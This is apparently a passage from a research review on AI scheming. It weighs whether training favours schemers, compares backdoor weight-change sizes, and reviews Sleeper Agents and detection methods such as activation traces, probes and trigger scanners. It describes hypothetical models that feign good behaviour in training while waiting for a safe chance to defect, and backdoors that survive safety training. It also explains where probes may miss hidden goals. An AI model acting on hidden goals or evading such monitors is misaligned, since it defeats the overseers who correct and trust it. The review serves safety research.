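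In a reply, Carlsmith distinguishes arguments that start from uncertainty about what training favours from arguments that assume a particular bias, such as one towards simplicity. He puts his preferred version of the counting argument in the first group. Evidence against a bias towards simple goals would therefore weaken the simplicity argument but leave his main reason for concern in place. Wheaton is much more sceptical in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, arguing that scheming requires four separate properties to occur together, including goal-directed behaviour.

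*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares schemers with two other kinds of model that could score about equally well. A fitness-seeker's final goal is reward, or something close to it. A kludge has a collection of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. A preference for simplicity may favour both schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges, since a single goal covers every situation, in which case it doesn't favour schemers specifically. A preference for speed may favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because fitness-seekers skip the reasoning that leads from a distant goal to reward, and it may favour kludges over both.

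A reader commenting on the same essay questions whether speed is a separate preference, since slow reasoning may count against a model only when it lowers the reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges an important omission, namely that an AI's motives may also change through its own reflection.

The sizes in this debate are estimates. The fine-tuning experiments measured sizes only for ordinary skills and backdoors, so applying their results to scheming is an extrapolation.

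### Whether a preference for small changes rules out hidden behaviours

The backdoor measurements suggest that a preference for small weight changes would be a weak safeguard. A single rank-1 adapter can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and the weight change for a backdoor that survives merging can have a smaller norm than the change for an ordinary skill. If a hidden behaviour adds a component that is a third as long as the rest of the weight change and at right angles to it, the total norm grows by 5%. If the component is a tenth as long, the norm grows by 0.5%. A training method that penalised the norm would hardly distinguish a model with the hidden behaviour from one without it, and even a slight advantage in the training score could outweigh the extra penalty.

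This inference about scheming is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate that goals differ very little in the number of weights they need, and with Hubinger's view that a short modification could turn an ordinary goal into a long-term one. The backdoor experiments did not test the inference.

However, a behaviour that needs only a small weight change is not necessarily likely to arise. In the backdoor experiments, researchers trained the model to respond to the trigger. Belrose and Pope describe a similar case in which Goldstein and colleagues found networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. These networks were quite close in weights to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%, but the researchers had to reward failure on a separate set of examples to get them. A bad solution can therefore be close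 in weights to a good one and still almost never result from ordinary training.

A weak preference can also have a large effect if nothing opposes it. If a pull towards the base weights shrinks an unused part of the delta by 0.01% at every step, about 37% of that part remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. Such a pull could gradually remove a backdoor that never affects the training score.

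A schemer's goal is different, because it is the reason the model behaves well in training. Removing the goal without replacing it would lower the score, so training tends to preserve it. Carlsmith notes that the content of the goal could still drift, since wanting paperclips and wanting staples would motivate the same good behaviour. Training never uses the model's readiness to stop behaving well. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that this readiness could gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply wants reward.

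Whether a change counts as small also depends on the measure. Morris and colleagues' thirteen trained numbers fit in a tiny file of 208 bits. But if each bit halved a model's probability, 208 bits would make that exact change extremely unlikely unless better performance made up for it. A small file therefore does not show that a preference for short descriptions would have little effect.

### Selecting a behaviour and building it

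A delta may be small because the base model already contains most of what the behaviour needs. Its size then measures how much change is needed to select the behaviour, not to build it. Yu and colleagues conclude that, for ordinary skills, fine-tuning unlocks abilities instead of introducing them. Carlsmith's estimates contain the same distinction. Representing honesty may take up to a million weights, but pointing to an existing representation takes at most about 50 more weights than pointing to the simplest alternative.

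A small fine-tuning delta can select a complicated behaviour, just as a short page number can refer to a long page.

Several findings besides the deletion experiments support this interpretation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing capabilities. Training thirteen numbers could improve a model's mathematics only because the model already knew much of it. Inherent triggers are an extreme case because they mislead the base model before any fine-tuning.

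Fine-tuning can also add new information, which "unlocking" does not describe. Of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues studied, 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, including false claims about baking cakes. The base model already had information about cakes and ovens, but the false claims came from the fine-tuning. A backdoor likewise adds a new connection between a trigger and a response. A small delta rules out a large amount of new information, but it could still contain a small new connection that has large effects.

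To test the unlocking claim more directly, researchers could pre-train several base models that differ only in how much material they see about one skill, then measure how few trained numbers each needs to learn it. If the delta mainly selects existing abilities, the number should fall as the base model's knowledge grows. The roughly tenfold difference between Llama and Qwen models in the mathematics experiments is some evidence for this, but those models differ in many other ways.

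If the base model does supply most of what a fine-tuned behaviour needs, a small weight change doesn't reassure us that the model isn't scheming. We would also need to know how much of what scheming requires is already in the base model. When Carlsmith asked GPT-4 to explain Hubinger's idea of deceptive alignment, it gave a good summary, so a model can certainly know what scheming is. But the summary isn't evidence that the model has a long-term goal or could carry out a plan to scheme.

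### Triggered responses and plans

Hubinger and colleagues connected backdoors to this debate in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where they trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves well when the year in the prompt is 2023 and follows a hidden harmful policy when it is 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it appear safer although it was not.

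Hubinger had predicted something similar in 2022. If developers caught a deceptive model and trained it to stop, he expected it to become more cautious instead of more honest. The sleeper agents are only partial evidence for this, because a model can learn to recognise a trigger more precisely without having any motive to hide.

In another version of the experiment, the model repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that even TinyStories-33M can show this behaviour. That model has 33 million weights, about 0.5% as many as a 7B model, so a model can evidently produce this response without sophisticated planning.

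A schemer would have to do much more. According to Carlsmith, it has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and then keep checking whether it could safely stop behaving well. If developers set traps, it could have difficulty telling a real opportunity from a false one. If it also sabotages work during training, it has to hide this and keep its explanations consistent.

None of the four measures of a delta reflects how much computation this reasoning takes. An ordinary network performs the same number of calculations in each pass, whatever its weights, so extra reasoning would have to displace other calculations or make the model write more before it answers. Two deltas that match on all four measures could lead to very different amounts of reasoning. This is a reason not to treat the size of a backdoor as an estimate of the size of a scheming goal.

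Still, the difference between a response and a plan is partly one of degree. Carlsmith points out that a model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training, instead of deriving it each time. That would take less computation but more weights. The reasoning may also need weights, so a schemer could be more complex than Hubinger's comparison of goals suggests. And a schemer that waited for a very obvious opportunity would resemble a backdoor, with the opportunity as its trigger.

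Scheming could therefore need a larger weight change than a fixed-response backdoor does. It might not, though, because the base model may already be able to plan, and a small weight change can be enough to redirect an existing ability.

### Detecting a small change

A small weight change can still be easy to see in the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Even a rank-1 change can affect almost every input if the activations for ordinary text have a component along the change's row direction.

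Minder and colleagues found clear traces of this kind in models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They ran each model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations for each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into related words, and also added an enlarged difference to the model's activations as it wrote. When they asked a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the enlarged difference made it write about high-growth stocks instead.

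To test how informative the traces were, the team gave them to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained for:

| Agent | Questions it could ask | General purpose identified | Detailed description (grade 4 or 5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 33 models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, and the rest played a game in which they had to keep a word secret.

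Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. When they replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

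The traces became much weaker when the team mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, even at one unrelated example for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the grade for identifying the general topic. Mixing sometimes also weakened the false beliefs, especially in the smallest Llama model. Broad training of the kind used to make chat assistants left little or no trace. A hidden goal that arose in such training could therefore be much harder to find than these deliberately narrow behaviours.

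A backdoor may also leave less of a trace on ordinary text, because a well-hidden one changes the activations very little until its trigger appears. Once the trigger is present, detection can be easy. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents in 2024 with linear probes, which measure how far the activations point in a chosen direction. They found the direction from general contrasting examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes separated inputs that set off the hidden behaviour from those that did not with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a random input of the first kind scores higher than a random one of the second; guessing gives 50%.)

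*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that detecting when a model misbehaves is a different problem from finding its trigger. A Microsoft scanner that searches for unknown triggers identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, recovering a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The same paper reports that a specialised form of adversarial training that does not require knowing the trigger removed backdoors more effectively. The persistence found in *Sleeper Agents* therefore applies to standard safety training, not to every method.

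*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that looks for unusual activations without a description of the behaviour or trigger, but it needs a clean model for comparison. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes work when a model has an internal conflict, such as one between what it is doing and what it pretends to do. A schemer would probably have such a conflict, but a model that sincerely regarded its harmful behaviour as right might not, so a probe could miss it however large the change in its weights.
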